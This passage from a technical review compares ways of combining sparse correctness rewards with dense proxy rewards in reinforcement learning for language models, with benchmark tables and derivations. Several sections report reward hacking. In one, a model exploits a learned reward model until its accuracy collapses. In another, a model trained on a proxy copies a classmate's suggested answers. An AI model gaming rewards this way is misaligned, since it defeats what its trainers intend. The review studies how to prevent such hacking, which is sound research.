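Each method did well in its inventors' own experiments, which used models of at most 8 billion parameters and mostly two rewards. The broadest comparison is in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, which trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to give correct but shorter answers. The accuracies are averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations across two or three training runs:

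| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

SAW and SA-MRPO were more accurate than DVAO and GDPO, but their answers were about 70% longer. Both methods reduced the weight on length as the model approached the limit, so they reached a different balance between accuracy and length. A GDPO run with a smaller fixed coefficient for length might have reached the same balance, but the comparison doesn't include one. The differences between SAW and SA-MRPO and between DVAO and GDPO are each about as large as the variation between runs. The GRPO result is harder to interpret because that run had an extra format reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model.

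Zheng and colleagues retested DVAO on tool calling. With the 3B model, DVAO scored 54.2% for accuracy and 97.0% for format, while GDPO scored 53.7% and 96.6%. These leads are smaller than the 3.9 and 10.8 points that Jiang and colleagues had reported with the same model and benchmark. With the 1.5B model, DVAO scored below GDPO on both measures, at 48.6% against 50.4% for accuracy and 93.5% against 97.1% for format.

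Different reward ranges may explain part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues kept both rewards between 0 and 1, while Zheng and colleagues let correctness range from −3 to 3. GDPO's normalization removes this difference in scale, but DVAO's weighted sum preserves it. If the correctness scores were otherwise the same, format had a sixth as much weight relative to correctness in Zheng and colleagues' DVAO runs as in Jiang and colleagues'.

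## How can a sparse reward be given priority over a dense one?

A designer who cares more about correct answers than short ones will usually lower the coefficient on length. Liu and colleagues tested this by training DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on staying within 4,000 tokens. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Length weight | Accuracy, GRPO | Too long, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GDPO |
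|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% | 1.0% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 0.9% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |

Before training, 54.2% of the answers were too long. Halving the length weight barely changed the result, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the model's adherence to the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximize the easier reward first, whatever the weights. If a model can fit almost every answer within the limit, any positive weight will probably teach it to do so eventually. Under GRPO, the length weight also cancels in groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong.

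Other methods build the priority into the way the rewards combine, so that it depends less on the coefficient.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues' alternative is a *conditioned reward*, also called a gate. An answer earns the length reward only if it is both short enough and correct. With a length weight of w, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer scores 1, and a short correct answer scores 1 + w. Every correct answer therefore scores higher than every wrong one, however small or large w is. Normalizing the two rewards separately can't reverse this order, because a wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one on either reward.

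With a length weight of 1, the results were:

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Too long | AIME accuracy | AIME too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GRPO | 68.3% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 68.8% | 0.2% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditioned | GRPO | 68.3% | 10.7% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| | GDPO | 70.4% | 4.9% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate also prevented most of the early drop in correctness, since short wrong answers no longer received any reward. With GDPO, all four conditioned runs (70.4–71.2%) were more accurate than all four ordinary ones (68.6–69.3%), which is better evidence that the gate helps than any single comparison. With GRPO, the gate did not improve average accuracy at a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.25, accuracy reached 70.6%, with 20.2% of answers too long.

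Liu and colleagues report that the weights had a more predictable effect after conditioning. This is true of GRPO, where the share of overlong answers rose steadily from 10.7% to 14.6%, 17.1% and 20.2% as the weight fell. But with GDPO, the share rose from 4.9% to 12.1% when the weight fell to 0.75, then hardly changed, reaching 13.8% at 0.25.

A gate works well for brevity or style, which matter little in a wrong answer, but badly for partial progress. In the running example of competition problems, 81% of groups contain no correct answer. A gate would set every progress score in those groups to zero, so neither reward would give any signal there. This protects the policy from a misleading dense reward, but it also prevents a helpful one from guiding the policy where the sparse reward can't, which is the reason for adding it.

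### Limiting the dense reward's advantage

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a softer rule called PAPO (Primary Advantage Policy Optimization). The designer names one reward as primary and the other as auxiliary. PAPO normalizes each within the group, then combines the two advantages according to whether they agree. If they have the same sign, or if either is zero, it adds them:

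A = A_pri + α A_aux

If they have opposite signs, it shrinks the primary advantage instead:

A = A_pri × (1 − tanh(α |A_aux| / |A_pri|))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The factor in brackets therefore stays above zero, so the auxiliary reward can weaken the primary advantage but can't reverse its sign. PAPO then subtracts the group's mean from the results and divides by their standard deviation.

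The earlier group of eight responses shows the effect. Normalizing correctness and format separately put a correct but badly formatted response below the wrong ones. Both the gate and PAPO restore the order:

| Kind of response | Number | Separate normalization | Format gated by correctness | PAPO, α = 1, before last step | PAPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 3 | 1.38 | 2.29 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
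| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | −1.65 | 0.23 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 4 | −0.62 | −1.77 | −0.64 | −0.89 |

Yuan and colleagues prove that a response with a positive primary advantage always ranks above one with a negative primary advantage. They acknowledge that subtracting the mean can still change the sign of a response's advantage. That happens here, so training would discourage the badly formatted correct answer, though less strongly than the wrong ones.

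PAPO helps most when the rewards conflict completely. If one response in eight is correct and it is also the only one over the length limit, its advantages are 2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for length. Adding the two advantages gives zero for every response, so the model learns nothing. PAPO reduces the correct response's advantage to 0.63 and the others' to −0.09. The final normalization then restores them to 2.65 and −0.38, the same values the correctness reward would give alone.

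The proof covers less when the primary reward is graded. For example, if two responses have primary advantages of 1.2 and 0.3, and auxiliary advantages of −1 and 1, PAPO gives them values of 0.38 and 1.30 before the last step. The auxiliary reward can reverse the order of the two responses because both primary advantages are positive.

The proof also doesn't cover primary advantages of zero, such as those in a group where every attempt fails. In such a group, PAPO keeps the full auxiliary advantage and the final division cancels α, so the dense reward alone determines the final advantages. With a gate, the dense reward has no effect on the group.

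### How well PAPO worked

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with correctness as the primary reward and a limit of 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one. They tested each model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and with random sampling. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy, greedy | Within limit, greedy | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit, sampled |
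|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 52.5% | 96.9% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 52.3% | 97.7% |
| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 89.9% |
| PPO | 43.6% | 76.9% | 50.1% | 95.1% |
| PAPO with PPO | 56.6% | 80.3% | 59.1% | 83.4% |

PAPO was clearly more accurate under both kinds of decoding. The averages somewhat overstate its lead because they give each 30-problem AIME set as much weight as a 500-problem set. Weighting by the number of problems cuts PAPO's lead over GRPO under greedy decoding from 8.9 points to about five.

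The results on length are less favourable. PAPO had the best length compliance when tested with greedy decoding, but the worst of the trained models when tested with sampling, which is also how the models generate text during training. With sampling, PAPO appears to trade some brevity for accuracy, which is what a designer who puts correctness first would want.

PAPO also works with a critic. Its PPO version gives each reward its own value head and combines the two advantages at every token, so the rewards can agree at one step of an answer and conflict at another. In a test that averaged over problems, separate heads alone raised accuracy from 54.5% to 55.7%, and adding PAPO's rule raised it to 61.1%.

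In a tool-use test, the auxiliary reward favoured fewer tool calls. GRPO and PAPO both averaged 0.33 calls per question, but PAPO answered 89.9% correctly and GRPO 87.7%. GDPO averaged 0.25 calls and scored 86.9%. It trailed PAPO most on hard questions, where a tool is often necessary, scoring 76.9% to PAPO's 84.9%. Yuan and colleagues also report that safety improved when they made it the primary reward and helpfulness the auxiliary one.

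The PAPO paper describes GDPO as a gating method, but its GDPO runs used separate correctness and length rewards with no gate between them. The experiments therefore show that PAPO can beat adding the advantages, but not whether it beats the simpler conditioned reward.

Both methods also depend on the primary reward being right. Even the best rule-based checker that Tao and colleagues tested rejected many correct responses. If a group contains one of these and another response that the checker accepts, a dense score could put the rejected response first in an ordinary weighted sum, but not with a gate or PAPO, however accurate the score is.

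### Grading responses within the checker's verdicts

Tao and colleagues keep the checker's order but grade the responses on each side of it. Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses *stratified normalization*. It splits a group into the responses that the checker accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores s within each set:

rejected: −a + 2a × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

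accepted: 1 − b + 2b × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

The minimum and maximum are taken over the set. Tao and colleagues set a and b to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and to 0.1 for harder or mixed ones. At 0.05, rejected responses score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Every accepted response scores higher than every rejected one as long as a + b is less than 1.

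Suppose the checker rejects three responses with reward-model scores of 2, 4 and 8 and accepts one with a score of 6. The rejected responses get rewards of −0.05, −0.017 and 0.05. The accepted response is the only one in its set, so the set's minimum and maximum scores are equal. The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so this response gets 0.95, the bottom of the range for accepted responses.

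The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. The scores are average accuracies on test problems that are easy or hard to check:

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| | Hard | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| | Hard | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
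| Mixed | Easy | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| | Hard | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO's lead over the reward model was smallest when the training problems were hard to check. This makes sense because, if the checker rejects every response, HERO's reward is just the reward model's score rescaled. GRPO's division then removes the rescaling, so a and b have no effect.

Such groups are risky because the reward model is exploitable. When Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model's scores alone with hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then almost to zero. HERO's order does not prevent this in a group where the checker accepts nothing.

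Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from grading the rejected responses, which a gate would leave ungraded. Grading only these, while giving every accepted response the same reward, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-check problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard-to-check ones. Some of this gain may come from rewarding correct answers that the checker had wrongly rejected, rather than from giving partial credit to wrong ones.

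Tao and colleagues also compared HERO with weighted sums of the two rewards. With the checker's weight at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, the sums scored 55.9–58.7% on easy-to-check problems and 60.2–61.4% on hard ones, while HERO scored 62.0% and 73.2%. This supports imposing an order, but the sums may have been poorly scaled. If the reward model's raw scores had a standard deviation of 5, a weight of 0.1 would reduce it only to 0.5, which is still more than a pass/fail reward could have with a weight of 0.9.

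HERO's second component multiplies all the rewards on a prompt by a factor of up to 2 or 3 when the reward model's scores vary widely. When it was added, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 62.0% on easy-to-check problems and from 69.4% to 73.2% on hard-to-check ones. But standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel a factor shared by the whole group. Unless the code applies the factor after normalization, these gains indicate how much the results vary by chance.

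### Scoring outcomes by attempt and progress by step

Agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen may take dozens of steps before they succeed or fail. *StainFlow* (2026) normalizes the outcome over attempts and the step scores over steps, and Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, follow the same method. Step t of attempt i gets

A = (R_i − μ_R) / σ_R + α (r_i,t − μ_P) / σ_P

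R_i is the outcome of attempt i, and μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the outcomes in the group. The score r_i,t measures how useful step t of that attempt was, and μ_P and σ_P are the mean and standard deviation of these scores across every step of every attempt in the group. Both papers set α to 0.5.

When the sparse and dense rewards are kept separate, a long attempt doesn't change the scale of the outcome reward. The coefficient also keeps its effect when every attempt fails because, unlike in Wang's household tasks, nothing divides the total afterwards.

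The formula doesn't guarantee that the outcome outweighs the step scores. If one attempt in eight succeeds, each step of a failed attempt starts at −0.38. A step that scores one standard deviation above average gains 0.5 and ends at 0.12, so training reinforces it. This is deliberate, since a failed attempt can contain good steps. If seven of the eight succeed, the steps of the one failure start at −2.65, and no plausible step score could raise them above zero.

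Dividing by σ_P also enlarges tiny differences between step scores. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) avoids this by normalizing only the outcome reward and adding the raw step reward times a coefficient. The coefficient then depends on the units of the step reward.

*StainFlow* trained Qwen3-VL-8B to use Android apps. Success on the AndroidWorld benchmark was 48.3% before training, 54.3% with the outcome reward alone and 60.3% with step scores from a 9-billion-parameter judge. A judge three times as large raised it to 62.3%. The smaller judge's step scores averaged 0.78 in successful attempts and 0.41 in failed ones, so they partly repeated the information in the outcome reward.

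Shang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on desktop tasks from OSWorld. A language model divided each attempt into subgoals, then scored every action and every subgoal. Over three evaluations, success averaged 30.4% when the reward was the outcome alone and 34.5% when these scores were added. This is weak evidence that the scores helped, because the standard deviation between evaluations was more than five points and the evaluations reused one trained model. On the 65 tasks that the agent hadn't trained on, the averages were 6.2% and 9.2%, a difference of two tasks.

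Their tests with cruder ways of dividing the attempts are more informative. All the runs with step scores used the same coefficient, and the tasks came from the presentation program Impress:

| Step scores | Judge's accuracy on labelled actions | Success on Impress |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.6% |
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Whole attempt as one group | 75.4% | 41.6% |
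| Subgoals found in each attempt | 81.2% | 43.3% |

The agent did better with more accurate judges, and with the least accurate judge it did worse than with no step scores. The differences are small relative to the variation between evaluations, but they suggest that careful normalization can't make up for poor step scores.

The judge reads about 70,000 tokens per attempt. Data collection slowed from 92 attempts an hour to 60 when it had to wait for the judge's scores, but only to 88 when the judge scored attempts in the background.

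### How much dense reward is enough?

The methods differ most when every attempt fails. In the running example, response C has the best progress score but a wrong answer. The table gives its advantage in the original group, where D is correct, and in the same group if D had also been wrong:

| Method | D is correct | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, with GRPO | −0.58 | 0 |
| PAPO, coefficient 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.34 |
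| Stratified normalization, range 0.05 | −0.44 | 1.34 |
| Separate normalization, coefficient 0.1, no final division | −0.44 | 0.13 |

The last row applies the two-level formula to whole responses, treating each as a single step. It is the only row in which the coefficient limits the dense reward in both groups. An advantage of 1.34 may be right for a struggling model if the progress score is accurate, but zero is safer if the model can exploit the score.

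Imposing an order therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a coefficient. Yuan and colleagues used an α of 1 in most experiments but 0.3 for tool use with PPO. Tao and colleagues found that a range of 0.05 worked best on easy-to-check problems, while 0.1 or 0.2 suited mixed ones. *SeekJudge* (2026), which averages an agent's step scores into one reward per attempt, gives that average a weight of 2, chosen before training and never tuned. Even with Liu and colleagues' gate, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 under GDPO raised accuracy by 0.8 points but nearly tripled the share of overlong answers, so the choice of weight depends on how much the designer wants to avoid long answers.

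## What changes when the true reward is measured on only some attempts?

An expert may have time to grade only one attempt in twenty, while an automatic judge scores them all. The true reward is then sparse because most of its values are missing. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes this from a reward that is sparse because it is usually zero. In a 2016 post on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Paul Christiano described the missing-reward setting, where the agent sees its reward on only a fraction of its episodes but should learn to do well on all of them.

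Let R be the true reward, P the dense proxy, and q the fraction of attempts that the expert grades. Let I be 1 for a graded attempt and 0 otherwise. The expert picks attempts at random, so I is independent of the attempt's quality.

### Four treatments of the missing grades

The trainer multiplies the gradient of each attempt's log-probability, S, by some number. With full grading that number is R, and the expected gradient is Cov(R, S). These are the options when grades are missing:

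| Treatment | Number used | Expected gradient | Variance that grading adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip ungraded attempts | R, averaged over graded attempts only | Cov(R, S) | As in a batch with a fraction q of the attempts |
| Fill in zero | I R | q Cov(R, S) | q(1 − q) R² |
| Divide by q | I R / q | Cov(R, S) | (1/q − 1) R² |
| Proxy plus correction | P + I(R − P)/q | Cov(R, S) | (1/q − 1)(R − P)² |

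The last three variances are for one attempt with fixed R and P. Rui Wang (2026) proves the last row in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, and setting P = 0 in that result gives the third row. The first two rows follow from I being 1 with probability q.

Suppose the expert grades each attempt with probability q = 0.05, and a correct attempt has true reward R = 1 and proxy reward P = 0.8. Using R/q for graded attempts and 0 for the rest gives this attempt a value of 20 if it is graded and 0 if not. The average is 1, equal to R, but the variance is 19. Using the proxy for every attempt and adding (R − P)/q to the graded ones gives 4.8 if the attempt is graded and 0.8 if not. The average is still 1, and the variance drops to 0.76.

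Skipping ungraded attempts and dividing by q are nearly the same method. Both learn only from the graded attempts, and they differ only in whether the trainer divides by the actual or the expected number of grades. Filling in zero keeps the right direction but shrinks the true reward's contribution to 5% of its full size. A dense reward that had a tenth of the true reward's influence would then have twice as much influence as the true reward.

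All of this assumes that the graded attempts are chosen at random. If the expert grades only attempts that look promising, skipping the others trains the model on an unrepresentative sample. The two methods that divide by q can handle uneven grading if the trainer knows each attempt's probability of being graded and divides by that instead.

### A test with an exploitable proxy

Rui Wang tested the last two treatments by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on short arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. The proxy was half a learned estimate of correctness and half a bonus for copying the classmate. A program could check every answer, but the trainer received the result for only 5% or 20% of responses.

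Training on the proxy alone left the model copying almost every suggestion, with an accuracy of 31.8%. With every response graded, it reached 98.2%. The partly graded runs gave these results, where the average is over nine checks during training:

| Reward | Final accuracy, 5% graded | Final accuracy, 20% graded | Average, 5% graded | Average, 20% graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward if graded, otherwise proxy | 32.0% | 44.8% | 42.3% | 63.7% |
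| True reward divided by q | 97.5% | 96.9% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| Proxy plus correction | 96.5% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Recalibrated proxy plus correction | 98.1% | 98.3% | 94.9% | 95.8% |

The first row shows a fifth treatment, which uses the true grade where there is one and the proxy elsewhere. The expected reward is qR + (1 − q)P, so when 5% of attempts are graded, the proxy has 95% of the weight. The other three methods all ended close to the result of full grading. They differed mainly in speed, in the order the variance formula predicts.

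Fitting the proxy took 4,096 graded responses before training began, which brought the recalibrated method at 5% to 5,384 grades in total. Dividing by q at 20% used 5,060 grades and learned somewhat more slowly. The experiment used three seeds and a small model that solved roughly 80% of the problems before training. It did not test skipping ungraded attempts, filling in zeros or dividing by a standard deviation. The trainer used RLOO, which compares each response with the mean of the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, does not rescale the result.

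### When the proxy adds noise

The correction reduces noise only if P is close to R, and a useful progress score may be far from R. In the running example of competition problems, the model succeeds 5% of the time. Wrong responses scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for progress, and the correct one scored 0.6. If these scores are typical, (R − P)² averages 0.27, while R² averages only 0.05. The noise from grading would therefore be more than five times as large with the raw progress score as without it.

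Shrinking the proxy fixes this. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) replaces P with λP in both places:

λP + I(R − λP)/q

The average is still R for any fixed λ, so the trainer can choose λ to minimize the variance. In the example, the best value is about 0.11, which lowers the noise from grading by 6% compared with λ = 0. The reduction is small because progress barely predicts correctness in those four responses. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) proves a similar result for combining a few accurate samples with many approximate ones. With the best coefficient, the variance falls whenever the two are correlated.

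Recalibration goes further and turns the proxy into an estimate of the chance of success. It has to use earlier grades, because if the trainer fitted the proxy to the same grades it used for the correction, the average would no longer be exactly R.

The correction also makes the proxy reward cancel out on average for problems that the model never solves. R is always 0 on these problems, so an ungraded attempt gets P and a graded one gets P − 20P = −19P. With one attempt in twenty graded, these rewards average to zero. This is the right result if the proxy is only a substitute for missing grades, but a designer who wants to give partial credit on unsolved problems has to add it as a separate reward with its own coefficient.

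### Standardizing cancels the division by q

Suppose a trainer divides the graded rewards by q and then standardizes the resulting stream, zeros included, before adding it to a dense reward. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of R. The stream I(R − μ)/q has the right average, R − μ. Its standard deviation is σ/√q, because it is 1/q times as large as R − μ but only on a fraction q of the attempts. Dividing by this standard deviation gives

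I(R − μ) / (σ√q)

which averages √q (R − μ)/σ. The true reward's effective weight is therefore √q of what it would be with full grading: 45% at q = 0.2, 22% at q = 0.05 and 10% at q = 0.01. Without the division by q, the result would be exactly the same. The factor 1/q cancels like any other coefficient applied before normalization.

When only 5% of attempts are graded, a dense reward with a coefficient of 0.1 would have 0.45 times the true reward's influence instead of 0.1 times. The true reward loses more weight if the trainer fills in zeros without first subtracting the mean. For a pass/fail reward with a 50% success rate, the effective weight then falls to 16% of what it would be if every attempt were graded, because the gaps between graded successes and filled-in zeros inflate the standard deviation.

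The trainer can keep the true reward's full weight by estimating μ and σ from the graded attempts alone, then dividing the normalized advantages by q. With few grades, σ needs a lower bound. Dividing the combined advantages by one number for the whole batch afterward, as GDPO does, preserves the ratio between the rewards. Matching advantage energies, as DARA does, would not be enough, because it would multiply the graded advantages by only 1/√q, which again leaves an effective weight of √q.

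These results are derivations, and neither Rui Wang's experiment nor the others in this section's literature measures the √q loss directly.

### Filled-in zeros inside a group

Group normalization adds another problem when the trainer fills in zeros for ungraded responses. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct and the expert grades only one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65, as if it were the only correct one. When 5% of responses are graded, such false differences appear in 34% of the groups in which every response is correct. The expert chooses which responses to grade at random, so the errors cancel on average, but each one adds noise as large as the signal from a real difference in correctness.

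The damage is worse when zero lies outside the reward's normal range. Suppose the reward is a measured property of molecules that runs from 5 to 9. If only one molecule in a group is measured, it gets a normalized reward of 2.65 whether it scored 5 or 9, so the model learns nothing from the measurement. This is the usual case, since 83% of the groups with any measured molecules have exactly one.

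Software can treat missing rewards as zeros without the designer noticing. In Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, a reward function can return "None" for responses it does not apply to. TRL's documentation page *grpo trainer* explains that the trainer then sums only the valid rewards, which has the same effect as adding zero for the missing one. This is harmless when a reward applies to every response to a prompt or to none, as intended, but not when an expert has graded one response in eight.

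Proxy plus correction also fails under group normalization. When the graded attempts are scattered across groups, 66% of groups of eight contain no graded attempt, and GRPO trains on those groups at full strength using only the proxy. In the other groups, the correction would sometimes have to be very large to compensate, but normalization limits every advantage in a group of eight to at most 2.65.

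### Scattered grades or whole groups

A lone graded response has no other graded response to be compared with. Han and Hu note that an estimator based on the sample mean needs at least two samples. The next table shows how many comparisons 400 grades provide, on average, across 1,000 groups of eight:

| | Scattered at random | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least one grade | 337 | 50 |
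| Groups with at least two grades | 57 | 50 |
| Pairs of graded responses in the same group | 70 | 1,400 |
| Groups with a graded success and a graded failure, at a 5% success rate | 6 | 17 |

When the expert scatters grades across groups, only about 6% of groups have two grades to compare. Grading whole groups instead gives twenty times as many pairs and about three times as many active groups. Scattering covers more prompts, which can be an advantage if the baseline comes from a critic or from the proxy, because a single grade in a group is then useful.

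The cost of grading often determines whether to grade every response to some prompts or scatter the grades across prompts. If the expensive part is finding a problem's reference answer, a program can then check all eight responses for free, so it makes sense to grade them all. *TraPO* (2025) works this way and reports results close to full supervision with 10% of the labelled data. If every grade requires a separate experiment, either approach is possible. Rui Wang scattered the grades and other studies labelled whole prompts, but none of them compares the two approaches at equal cost.

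Labelling whole prompts rather than individual attempts avoids false differences within a group, but it doesn't remove the proxy's bias. *GeoMin* (2026) describes the usual hybrid, which uses the verified reward on labelled prompts and a proxy on the others. Without a correction, most of the training still follows the proxy.

### Correcting whole groups, and accepting some bias

Grading whole groups makes the correction compatible with GRPO. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the labelled groups with both the true reward and the proxy, normalizes each separately, and corrects the proxy's gradient by the difference between the two. Mixing the rewards first and normalizing once would not work, because mixing rewards does not mix their standard deviations in the same way.

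More proxy scores can reduce the noise only so far. If the gradients from the true reward and the proxy have a correlation of 0.8, an unbiased correction still has at least 36% of the variance of training on the labelled groups alone, however many unlabelled groups the trainer adds. To get below this floor, Frankel and colleagues apply only a fraction a of the correction:

a = B² / (B² + V)

B is the size of the proxy's bias in the gradient, and V is the variance floor. If B² equals V, the method applies half the correction and halves the expected squared error of the update.

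Llama-3.2-3B, trained on school mathematics problems with groups of eight, reached 72.1% accuracy with 5% of prompts labelled and 75.2% with 30%. An unbiased correction scored 1.5 to 2 points lower. Training on the labelled prompts alone, or pooling the two kinds of reward without a correction, did worse still.

The rule minimizes the error of each update on its own, which may give the proxy too much weight, because a bias that always points the same way adds up over many updates while noise tends to average out. The estimate of B² is also least reliable when labels are scarce. It comes from comparing two halves of the labelled batch and can turn out negative by chance. The method then sets both the estimate and *a* to zero, so that update uses only the proxy. The mathematics experiment used a noisy reward model and did not test a proxy with a loophole like the copying bonus. Frankel and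 colleagues also describe a variant that drives the bias towards zero as training continues, which would be safer for a proxy that the model can exploit.
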